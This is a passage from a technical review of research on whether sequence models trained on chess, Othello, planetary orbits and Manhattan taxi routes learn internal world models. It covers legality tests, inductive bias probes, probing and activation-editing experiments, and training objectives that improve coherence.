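| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77 | 14.9 | 19.0 | 64.4 |
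| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85 | 10.7 | 28.7 | 48.1 |

The networks trained on the largest random set and on the Lichess set made almost the same share of legal moves in test games, but the Lichess network did far better against every opponent except the friendly one. The original look-ahead opponent beat the Lichess network in only about 38.5% of games.

These rates include games in which the network wrongly predicted that play was over. Excluding those games makes the effect of more training data much clearer. As the number of random training games grew from 500,000 to 10 million, the share of games in which the look-ahead opponent got the network to make an illegal move fell from 84.2% to 44.5%, while the opponent's overall success rate hardly changed.

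In human games, an early ending is not clearly a mistake. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because someone resigns or the players agree to a draw, and the training data mark these stops as the end of the game. The friendly opponent's successes against the Lichess network are mainly early endings, which occurred in 21.2% of games, while illegal moves occurred in only 3.0%. When that network played both sides, it broke the rules in 42.7% of games, more often than against the look-ahead opponent. Many of these failures may be accurate predictions of when people stop playing.

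### Games longer than any in training

Networks trained on all the legal moves appear to do worse. The Lichess version failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent, compared with 10.7% for the next-move version. But the all-legal-moves network also played longer games, averaging 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50. The next-move network plays to win, so it presumably checkmates a random opponent quickly. The other network does not favor strong moves over other legal ones, and its games continue past 150 moves, where Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly become extremely unreliable.

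Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board, because such a board would not depend on the number of moves played. A simpler explanation is the networks' design. They follow GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the activations. Training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the longest game, so even a network that tracked the board perfectly would receive meaningless numbers there.

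Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with the LLaMA design, which has no such vectors. Some of these networks, especially those trained on all the legal moves, could still play legally after move 150. However, they were less sound overall, made most of their errors before move 150 and still changed markedly around that point. The untrained vectors are therefore probably not the only cause.

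The breakdown of errors also suggests that something unusual happens in long games. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network trained on all the legal moves played an illegal move in 15.1% of games and wrongly ended the game in 1.6%. In about three-quarters of games it failed in some other way, possibly by producing output that was not a move, which the paper lists as a separate type of error.

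Chess games can legally last longer than 150 moves, so these failures disprove soundness, but they are poor evidence about whether a network tracks the board in games of normal length.

### Starting from unusual positions

The Lichess network's apparent soundness depends heavily on familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity replaced these openings with random legal moves before letting the opponents take over.

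| Opening | Random opponent succeeds (%) | Look-ahead opponent succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10.7 | about 38.5 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 86.4 |

The 150-move limit cannot explain most of the change, even though starting later brings a game closer to it, because 20 random moves already raised the look-ahead opponent's success rate by 28 points. Weaker play may explain part of the change. Karvonen's chess network imitated weak players after a random opening, and a network that does this would take longer to win, giving its opponent more turns.

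Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on strong games assign most of their probability to a few good moves, which returns play to positions like those in training. If so, the low failure rate after familiar openings partly reflects which positions the network reaches, not only how well it has learned the rules.

### A wrong model or an imperfect one

A network could fail these tests because it has learned rules that differ from those of chess, or because it has learned the right rules but occasionally misapplies them. A high success rate for the look-ahead opponent does not show which is the case, because the opponent examines so many positions that it would find even rare errors.

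Take the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, which plays illegal moves 0.14% of the time in test games. Its games against the look-ahead opponent last about 51.5 moves after the opening, so White has about 26 turns. With roughly 30 legal moves to try on each turn, the opponent examines about 780 positions. If slips were independent, the chance that at least one of these positions produced an illegal reply would be

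1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰ ≈ 0.66

The opponent actually induced an illegal move in 44.5% of games. The calculation is rough, since neighbouring positions are similar and the opponent does not always choose the move that would succeed. But it shows that scattered errors can produce a failure rate of this size.

The errors are partly systematic, however. They become much more common after unusual openings. Networks trained on random games or on all the legal moves have most trouble with the king, while next-move networks trained on the large sets of purposeful games have most trouble with pawns. Even when Balogh and Jelasity had the networks choose at random among their four top-ranked options, the look-ahead opponent beat the network trained on 10 million random games 95.8% of the time. They conclude that this opponent finds gaps in a network's knowledge and not just one-off errors.

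Those gaps could be in the network's representation of the board or of the rules. A network that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or to move one of its opponent's pieces, clearly has the position wrong. The most common errors, such as moving a piece that is blocked or that must stay to protect the king, are less revealing because they could result from a mistake about where another piece is, a missing rule or a failure to apply a learned rule.

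Replaying the same position through different move orders would help identify why a network makes an illegal move. If it made the same illegal move after every history, it would probably have a wrong rule for that position. If only some histories led to the error, the cause would more likely be a mistake in tracking the board. The published success rates show that none of the networks is sound, but they do not show that the networks learned a game other than chess.

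### Which histories a network treats alike

How a network learns a new task can also show how it groups histories. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduces a test of this called an inductive bias probe. The test fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a new task, rather than reading a frozen network's activations as the word "probe" might suggest. A small dataset leaves many possible answers for other inputs, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these answers over others.

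The simplest version uses a track of numbered squares, like the one in the counter example, with an extra move for staying put. It works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each square to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 histories, label each according to the square where it ends, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Ask the copy to label histories that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

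Starting from square 1, the histories R R and R R R L both end on square 3. A network that groups histories by square should give them the same label every time, even if only one was in the fine-tuning data. R R R ends on square 4, whose label came from a separate coin toss, so over many repetitions the network should often label it differently from R R.

The test produces two scores, before rescaling:

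R = P(same predicted label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same predicted label | different states)

After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. A network that gives every history the same label has a perfect R but a D of zero, so both scores are needed, as with the compression and distinction tests. The scores depend only on whether two histories share a state, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher describes an Othello disc as "black" or "mine".

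The researchers tested five kinds of network on a five-square track and on Othello. The table shows three of them, with and without training on next moves before fine-tuning. LSTM and Mamba-2 read a sequence one item at a time and update a fixed-size memory.

| Network | Track, R | Track, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
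| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five trained networks ranked a legal move first at least 99% of the time in both settings. On the track, training raised R for every design, but the transformer had the lowest scores of the five. On Othello, training left the transformer's R unchanged and lowered its D.

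The Othello test uses 210 openings made of the same ten moves in different orders, so a network can't score well just by recognising that one history is a reordering of another. The scores therefore cover only the first ten moves of the game.

The paper concludes that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks, but its other results show that training on moves taught them something useful about the board. The researchers trained the networks to report facts that depend on the board, and all five designs did better on every such task when they had first been trained on next moves. For the transformer, this prior training raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour has more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half.

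The paper's correlations do not support its further claim that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these tasks. For accuracy, it reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores, with R / (1 − D) as the summary of inductive bias, gives the same sizes but makes all three negative. One untrained network dominates the result, because its D of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5.

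### States with the same legal moves

The researchers tested whether the networks group together states with the same legal moves, such as squares 2, 3 and 4 of the five-square track, by calculating D separately for pairs of such states and for pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer on Othello, D was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. On the track, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. D was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in the other designs.

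They also fine-tuned a network to reproduce the full Othello board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The gaps in D have another possible explanation, because states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. On the track, two different squares with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for squares with different legal moves. A network that stored its exact position but tended to give nearby squares similar labels would show the same kind of gap. Comparing only pairs at the same distance would remove this problem. Legal moves also cannot explain all of the low scores, since the transformer's D on Othello is only 0.63 even when the legal moves differ.

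### Good orbits and a wrong force law

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. One hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

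Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The masses, relative positions and relative velocities form the state, which determines where the planet goes next. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

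They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for other systems. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. When applied to the output of a simple predictor given the true state, it returned Newton's law every time.

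The five formulas are better evidence that no short law fits the network's predictions than that the network follows five laws. The paper interprets them as different laws that the network applies to different galaxies, but all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on the same kind of simulated system.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. They asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any model's predictions. All three models date from 2025, and the test covered only five solar systems.

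### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the frozen network. On 50 test sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with only 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network's predictions. Fine-tuning had weakened information about speed and distance in the deeper layers but preserved information about mass.

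Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of the Sun. That criticism applies to an experiment in the original paper that used only our solar system. But the 9,000 systems used for the symbolic regression had stars of between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the regression didn't recover the correct law there either.

The linear probe does not show that the network calculates forces. Force divided by the planet's mass is its acceleration, and over short time steps this is approximately

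a ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²

where xₜ is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps. This is a weighted sum of two known positions and the next one. Any network that predicts the next position accurately, and stores all three in a linear form, therefore lets a linear probe read the acceleration. Internò and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on the raw inputs, which reached a correlation of 0.45, but those inputs do not include the predicted position. A baseline that did include it would be much harder to beat.

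They are still right that a failure after fine-tuning is ambiguous. It may come from the original network, the new data or the way the researchers updated the weights. A success may also come from the fine-tuning rather than the original network. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues started with a network that predicted the explosions badly and from which their linear probe could recover almost nothing. Full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the task.

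Fine-tuning does not always erase useful information. In experiments with a cube puzzle, *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) found that networks with more prior training on the cube's states performed better after fine-tuning, and that their performance tracked probe accuracy. Overwriting also seems unlikely to explain the Othello scores. Cutting fine-tuning from 100 steps to 10 raised the transformer's R only from 0.70 to 0.78 and lowered its D from 0.62 to 0.59.

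### Kepler's orbits without Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the orbit result. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins per axis rather than as a number. Each bin had its own vector with random starting values, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this imperfectly. A linear probe could predict a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds.

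The bins are also coarse compared with the effect of gravity. Each is about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With observations a week apart, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth's next position about one bin width from where straight-line motion would put it. For more distant planets the shift is smaller than a bin, so the network has to combine many observations to detect it.

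Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. When a network could use the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The high score for the force is unsurprising, because predicting the next position from two others is almost the same task as finding the acceleration.

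The result for the longer history is more informative. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and his description is compact and accurate. The networks that encoded the ellipse also predicted long stretches of an orbit better than those that encoded the force. A network that encodes the ellipse could fail every test for Newton's law and still have learned something true and general about how planets move.

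*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* acknowledges that the inductive bias probe can only test for a world model that the researcher specifies. Fine-tuning the original orbit network to predict each ellipse's size and shape, instead of the force, would show whether it had learned Kepler's description.

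## What the taxi model holds inside

The random-walk taxi model generates routes that do not fit the streets of Manhattan. Either its map is wrong, or the map is right and the model sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. Beckmann and colleagues argue in a September 2026 preprint that the map is right. They studied the same 48-layer network that Vafa and colleagues had tested, reading and editing its activations, which are lists of 1,600 numbers.

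### Intersections and teleportation

To find out how the model represents an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over up to 100 visits and subtracted the average for all intersections:

u = c − c̄

Averaging the model's activations at each intersection gives one vector per intersection. The taxi's predicted location on a new ride is the intersection whose vector is closest to the current activations. At layer 18 this prediction was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. It was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections tested. A method that only takes averages has little capacity to compute the taxi's position itself, so the usual worry about powerful probes hardly applies.

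The vectors also contain geographic information. A linear predictor trained on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988. The same procedure on an untrained copy of the model gave 0.534 and 0.474, perhaps because the input includes the origin, and rides that end near each other often start near each other. Beckmann and colleagues do not claim that the model uses these coordinates.

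They do claim that it uses the intersection vectors, and they tested this with an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. They let the taxi drive to X, then changed the activations h at layer 11:

h′ = h − 1.5u(X) + 1.5u(T)

The edit succeeds if the model's top-ranked choice becomes the move that leads from T to the destination. It succeeded in 93.0% of 200 test cases. The model never ranked that move first without the edit, and ranked it first in 8.0% of cases when the edit used random intersections. Promoting the legal exits from T would not by itself explain the result, because a typical intersection has two exits and the correct one would rank first only about half the time.

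The paper's most prominent figure is that teleportation works for 99.3% of the intersections it could test. This counts an intersection as a success if the edit works in a single case. There were about six cases per intersection, so even a method with an 8% chance in each case would pass for

1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.39

of them. The more informative figure is 94.0%, the share of intersections for which the edit worked in more than half of the cases.

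### From exits to streets

The average activations for an intersection also reveal which moves are legal there. Beckmann and colleagues used a "logit lens", which applies the network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. At layer 31, they counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections, whereas always guessing the most common set would be right for 9.6%.

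A list of exits is not yet a street map, because it leaves out where each exit leads. Two further tests address this:

- In the steering test, Beckmann and colleagues replaced most of a short prompt with average activations, added the vector for one intersection and fed in a legal move. They then checked which intersection's vector had grown most in the activations that followed. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.
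- In the probing test, they trained eight linear probes, one for each direction of travel, to predict the vector of the intersection that a move would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for moves that the taxi did not take.

The probes learned from correct streets, so some of the map they recover may come from their training rather than from the model. Since the activations contain coordinates, a probe for northward moves could learn to shift the position slightly north and choose the nearest intersection. A baseline probe trained only on the coordinates would show how accurate this method is.

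The steering test avoids that problem, because nobody trained it on streets, but it gives odd results on other models. In a smaller model trained on the same routes, the top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% during training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore count a high steering score as evidence of a street map and a low one as inconclusive. They suggest that the artificial prompt omits earlier positions that the model normally relies on. That is plausible, but it means that no result of the test can count against their claim.

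For the large random-walk model, both tests support the same conclusion. Neither gives a perfect map, and it is hard to tell whether the missing streets are errors in the model or in the measurement.

### Tracking the taxi and steering it

The model tracks the taxi using its own record of recent positions, which Beckmann and colleagues call a look-back window. When they erased the position information from the activations at earlier moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept only the most recent past position, 91.7% when they kept six and 99.2% when they kept 20. Erasing the same number of random directions had no effect.

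As with Othello-GPT, the number of layers limits how many one-move position updates the model can make in sequence. By layer 18 it could have made at most 18, so on longer rides some updates must combine an older position with several later moves.

The choice among legal moves depends on what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the activations where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, they sorted states from many rides into 16 groups by that direction and averaged each group. On new rides, the compass had a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction with a median error of about 18 degrees.

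With the compass removed, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but at least 99.5% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane left that share at 94%. The model therefore has partly separate mechanisms for staying on the streets and for reaching the destination.

Another direction in the model's activations controls how much the taxi wanders. Pushing the activations along it shortened successful routes from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, but the share of trips that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model was trained on random walks and normally imitates their wandering, but this simple edit can make its routes fairly direct.

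### Thousands of intersections in a small space

If the model has all this, its illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 1,600 dimensions has at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but the model has to represent over 4,500 intersections. The model also leaves most of the space for other information. About 90% of the variance among the intersection vectors lies in 244 dimensions, and a vector's nearest neighbour is on average only 48 degrees away.

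Overlap makes the position easier to misread. Let u(T) be the true intersection's vector, scaled to length 1. The activations, measured from their average, are then

s·u(T) + r

where s is the strength of the position signal and r is everything else, perpendicular to u(T). A wrong intersection W, at an angle θ to the true one, gets the higher score if

r·u(W) > s(1 − cos θ)

For a typical nearest neighbour, cos θ is about 0.67. With a healthy signal of 450, the noise in that direction has to exceed 149, about three times its usual size of 50. With a signal of 171, the median in the most damaged states that Beckmann and colleagues found, the noise only has to exceed 56. There are thousands of wrong intersections, so the noise will often exceed 56 for at least one of them.

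They reproduced the effect by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the model had located the taxi correctly. The model then began to make illegal turns.

This is more likely when the destination is far away, because the signal tends to weaken with distance, and when the taxi has made many moves, because the noise grows with each one. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination in the prompt, from a near one to a far one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. The worst combination is a taxi that has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the trips used to reconstruct the map, where they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

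### Why most slips do no harm

The model misplaces the taxi more often than its illegal turns suggest. On the map-drawing trips, the wrong intersection scores highest at 1.52% of steps. If these slips were spread evenly, a trip of 60 moves would contain at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9848⁶⁰ ≈ 0.60

Yet only 8.5% of trips include an illegal turn.

Part of the reason is that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the model confuses an intersection that has exits north and east with another that has the same exits, its next move will still be legal. The look-back window then often restores the right position, since the earlier entries are still correct.

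The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of the vectors were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This slightly overstates the effect because each average includes the vector being compared with it, which matters in small groups. By a stricter measure, 61% of intersections have a nearest neighbour with the same legal moves.

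*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* treated the grouping of states with the same legal next moves as a sign that a network learns only enough about the state to predict the next move. In the taxi model, this grouping exists alongside vectors that distinguish nearly every intersection. The grouping may also be a by-product of prediction, since activations that contain the legal next moves will be more similar where those moves are the same.

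### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 illegal turns and sorted nearly all of them into four types:

- In a fatal slip, the top-scoring intersection is wrong and only moderately similar to the true one. The two share about a third of their legal moves, so a move that is legal at one is often illegal at the other.
- In a silent slip, the right intersection still scores highest, but wrong ones are active enough to promote their own exits.
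- In full corruption, the signal is so weak that the top-scoring intersection has almost nothing in common with the true one.
- In a give-up slip, the destination is still far away late in the trip, and a signal that promotes stopping appears together with unusually strong noise.

The same types occur in all three tests, in different proportions. The last column shows the share of the probability of an illegal move that disappeared on the map-drawing trips when Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the directions that encode position.

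| Type of failure | Map-drawing trips (%) | Detour trips (%) | Compression test (%) | Illegal probability removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 24.7 | 32.7 | 24.9 | 80 |
| Silent slip | 23.9 | 9.0 | 21.7 | 90 |
| Full corruption | 28.7 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 63 |
| Give-up slip | 16.2 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 74 |

Strengthening the true position's signal also reduced the illegal probability, by 56% in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. On detour trips, random edits of the same size reduced it by at most 9%.

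These repairs use information the model lacks at that moment, because the researchers have to know where the taxi is before they can strengthen the right signal or decide what counts as noise. The repairs show that the later layers choose legal moves when they receive a clear position, but not that the model could have recovered the position by itself.

### Illegal turns and unreached destinations

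The new failure rates look much lower than the original ones mostly because they measure different things. The 20% of map-drawing routes that Vafa and colleagues counted as invalid include legal routes that end in the wrong place. Counted that way, the new run's failure rate was about the same, since 8.5% of trips included illegal turns and about another 10% stayed on the streets but did not reach their destination.

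Many of those trips probably ran out of moves. The training sequences had no more than about 100 moves, and the model's routes are indirect. The median destination in this test was 32 moves away by the shortest route, and a route 3.7 times that long would take nearly 120 moves. In a separate sample of 3,000 long trips, 383 ended at the wrong place or never stopped, and their median length was 99 moves.

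If only 8.5% of the model's own routes contained an illegal turn, the original control, which altered one turn in 20% of valid routes, had more than twice as many damaged routes. Yet the control did less damage to the map. The number of errors therefore cannot explain the false streets, but a model that loses the taxi's position could still produce them. Researchers could test this by redrawing the map from trips on which they keep correcting the model's position.

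The detour results are harder to reconcile. With 75% adversarial detours, Beckmann and colleagues measured a success rate on 10,000 trips that is more than two standard errors above the original 51%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Apart from illegal turns, most failures were stops at the wrong place. They also found that a single forced move does not noticeably weaken the position signal. Repeated detours cause failures by keeping the taxi far from its destination late in the trip, where the signal is weak.

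### What the compression test measures

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the right intersection after both routes in a pair, even when the pair failed the compression test, so they conclude that the failures arise later, during the continuations.

Their experiment with fixed routes and varying destinations shows how the failures build up with distance.

| Distance to destination (moves) | Median continuation (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
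|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Illegal moves are common enough to account for these failures. At a distance of 21 to 30 moves, the 30 continuations for a pair contain about

30 × 72 × 0.00027 ≈ 0.58

illegal moves. If they were scattered at random and each one caused a mismatch, about 44% of pairs would fail. Only 18% did. But the table does not show that illegal moves caused the mismatches, since both become more common with distance.

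The compression score may not mainly reflect how often a model loses the taxi's position. If it did, the smaller random-walk model should have done better, since it loses the position about a third as often as the larger model and makes an illegal turn on only 3.3% of map-drawing trips. Yet Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.523 for it, almost the same as the larger model's 0.524. This comparison is not conclusive, because Teoh and colleagues, who trained the smaller model, had reported 0.65. Legal turns with probabilities close to the test's threshold may contribute to both models' failures.

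A poor model can also score high, because it can be equally wrong after two routes and so continue both in the same way. After 200 training updates, another copy of the smaller model scored 0.404, although it stayed on the streets in only 1.8% of trips.

In a final experiment, Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's vector to the large model's activations after every move. The share of map-drawing trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. The edit removed about two-thirds of the trips with illegal turns, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A stronger or better-placed edit might have prevented more failures. The experiment shows that lost positions contribute to all three kinds of failure, but it leaves most of the detour and compression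 failures unexplained.

### The shortest-path models

The case for a faithful map applies only to the models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues also ran their main tests on the shortest-path models, choosing the best layer for each test in each model.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time (%) | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
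| Intersections where teleportation usually works (%) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| Streets read correctly by probes (%) | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 | 81.9 |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits (%) | 18.1 | 22.3 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Error when steering the compass (degrees) | 25.8 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Map-drawing trips without an illegal turn (%) | 71.7 | 74.7 | 91.5 | 96.7 |

The shortest-path models represent direction but, by these measures, have a very poor map of the streets. For these models, the new evidence supports the original conclusion. Following the direction from origin to destination may be enough for their training task, since it is a good guide along most of a shortest path.

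*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* reported a probe accuracy of 0.91 for the shortest-path model, which seems to conflict with the first row. The difference comes from the method. In a separate comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a trained probe located the taxi in that model 92.3% of the time, and the averaged vectors 53.9%. However, edits along the probe's direction worked in 20.5% of teleportation cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged vectors. The intersection can therefore be decoded from the shortest-path model, but there is little sign that the model uses it in the form the probe reads.

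*Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, a separate study of networks trained to move around small grids, also found that what a network learns depends on the type of route it is trained on. Networks trained on random walks developed a map-like representation, while those trained on shortest paths learned a fundamentally different method.

Beckmann and colleagues also retrained the smaller random-walk model and measured it at 12 points during training. After 3,000 of 300,000 updates, its average vectors gave the right exits for 98.0% of intersections, and the compass was nearly as accurate as it would get. But only 21.8% of intersections could be decoded reliably, rising to 95.1% after 30,000 updates. The network seems to sort intersections by their exits first and tell them apart later.

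The same run shows that measurements based on averages can mislead. After 1,500 updates, the averaged vectors gave the right exits for 86.8% of intersections, but the model completed only 3.3% of map-drawing trips without an illegal turn. Averaging many visits removes noise that affects the model on every trip, so an averaged map can look far better than anything the model can use.

### Correspondence and use

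Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing something. One is structural correspondence, which requires that internal states can be matched to things in the world so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In the taxi model, vectors match intersections, and the change in activations produced by a move matches a street.

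With enough freedom to choose the matching, almost any complicated system corresponds to almost any other. Nicholas Shea therefore argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that correspondence isn't enough, and that a system must also use, or exploit, it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes broad agreement that a system exploits a correspondence when it performs some task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles the relevant part of the world, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

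Williams's main example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these links to find a short path to a goal.

Beckmann and colleagues cite teleportation as their evidence of exploitation. It shows that the model uses the vector for an intersection, but the correspondence lies in the relations between intersections, and teleportation hardly tests those. The destination is always one move away, so information about the exits and the direction of the goal may be enough. The look-back window is better evidence. To get from a past position to the current one, the model has to combine that position with later moves, and the result is correct only if it matches where the streets lead.

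So far, the evidence suggests that the model uses its street map to keep track of the taxi, not to plan a route as a rat might. The compass favours moves in the general direction of the destination, which is different from searching the map for a path. A more demanding test would edit a single connection inside the model, so that a move north from one intersection led to a different intersection than before. If the model uses its map, the taxi position decoded from it and its later moves should be correct for the altered city.

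Williams also warns that an internal structure may match the world only because it matches something else that explains the behaviour better. For a language model, that could be the structure of text. Similarly, the taxi model receives only symbols, so its map might represent which sequences of symbols are valid rather than the streets. These two possibilities are hard to separate here because the street network determines which sequences are valid.

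### Whether a good map answers the objection

The reply undermines one inference in the original study, that the model has no accurate map because its routes fit no map. The random-walk model has a separate vector for nearly every intersection and uses these vectors to choose legal moves, and correcting the position prevents most illegal turns on the map-drawing trips. These results would be hard to explain if the model had only an incoherent street map.

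An accurate internal map does not make the model coherent. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the sequences a model can generate, and a model that sometimes misreads an accurate map still generates invalid ones. They could also object that a map nobody can read reliably is of little use to a driver, even if researchers can extract it by averaging 100 visits and choosing the best layer. Beckmann and colleagues partly accept this, since they propose measuring separately how well a model represents its surroundings, tracks its position and chooses a route, instead of asking whether it "has" a world model.

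The two faults need different remedies. A model with the wrong streets has to learn the correct ones, while a model that loses track of its position late in long trips may only need more training on such trips. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long trips to the training data but have not tried it.

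## Training changes that raise coherence

The taxi models' incoherence could come from next-move prediction itself or from the data and networks used with it. The objective does not make incoherence inevitable. The synthetic Othello network was trained only to predict the next move and passed the coherence tests almost perfectly, and any model that predicted next moves exactly would recover the automaton. But real networks' predictions are only approximate, and the objective does little to make a transformer keep a full summary of the current state, because the transformer can attend to earlier tokens when it needs a fact such as the destination.

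Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, update a fixed-size summary of their input at each step. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) calls this a natural bias for tracking state, and notes that transformers have failed at state-tracking tasks on sequences of lengths not seen in training. Two groups have tried to give transformers a similar bias by adding prediction targets during training.

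### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues call their added objective next-latent prediction, or NextLat. It uses the transformer's final-layer activations hₜ, from which the transformer calculates its scores for the next move. A small second network g receives hₜ and the move that actually came next, xₜ₊₁, and predicts the activations that the transformer will have after that move:

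ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The training loss adds two penalties to the usual next-move error, one for the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and the real hₜ₊₁ and one for any difference between the move probabilities computed from them. On the taxi data, Teoh and colleagues also trained g to predict up to eight moves ahead by applying it repeatedly. They treated the real hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target to discourage the trivial solution of making all states alike. They discarded g after training, so the transformer generates routes in the usual way.

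The network g has no access to earlier moves. If the destination will affect a turn three moves from now, hₜ must already contain the destination, or g will predict the later states badly.

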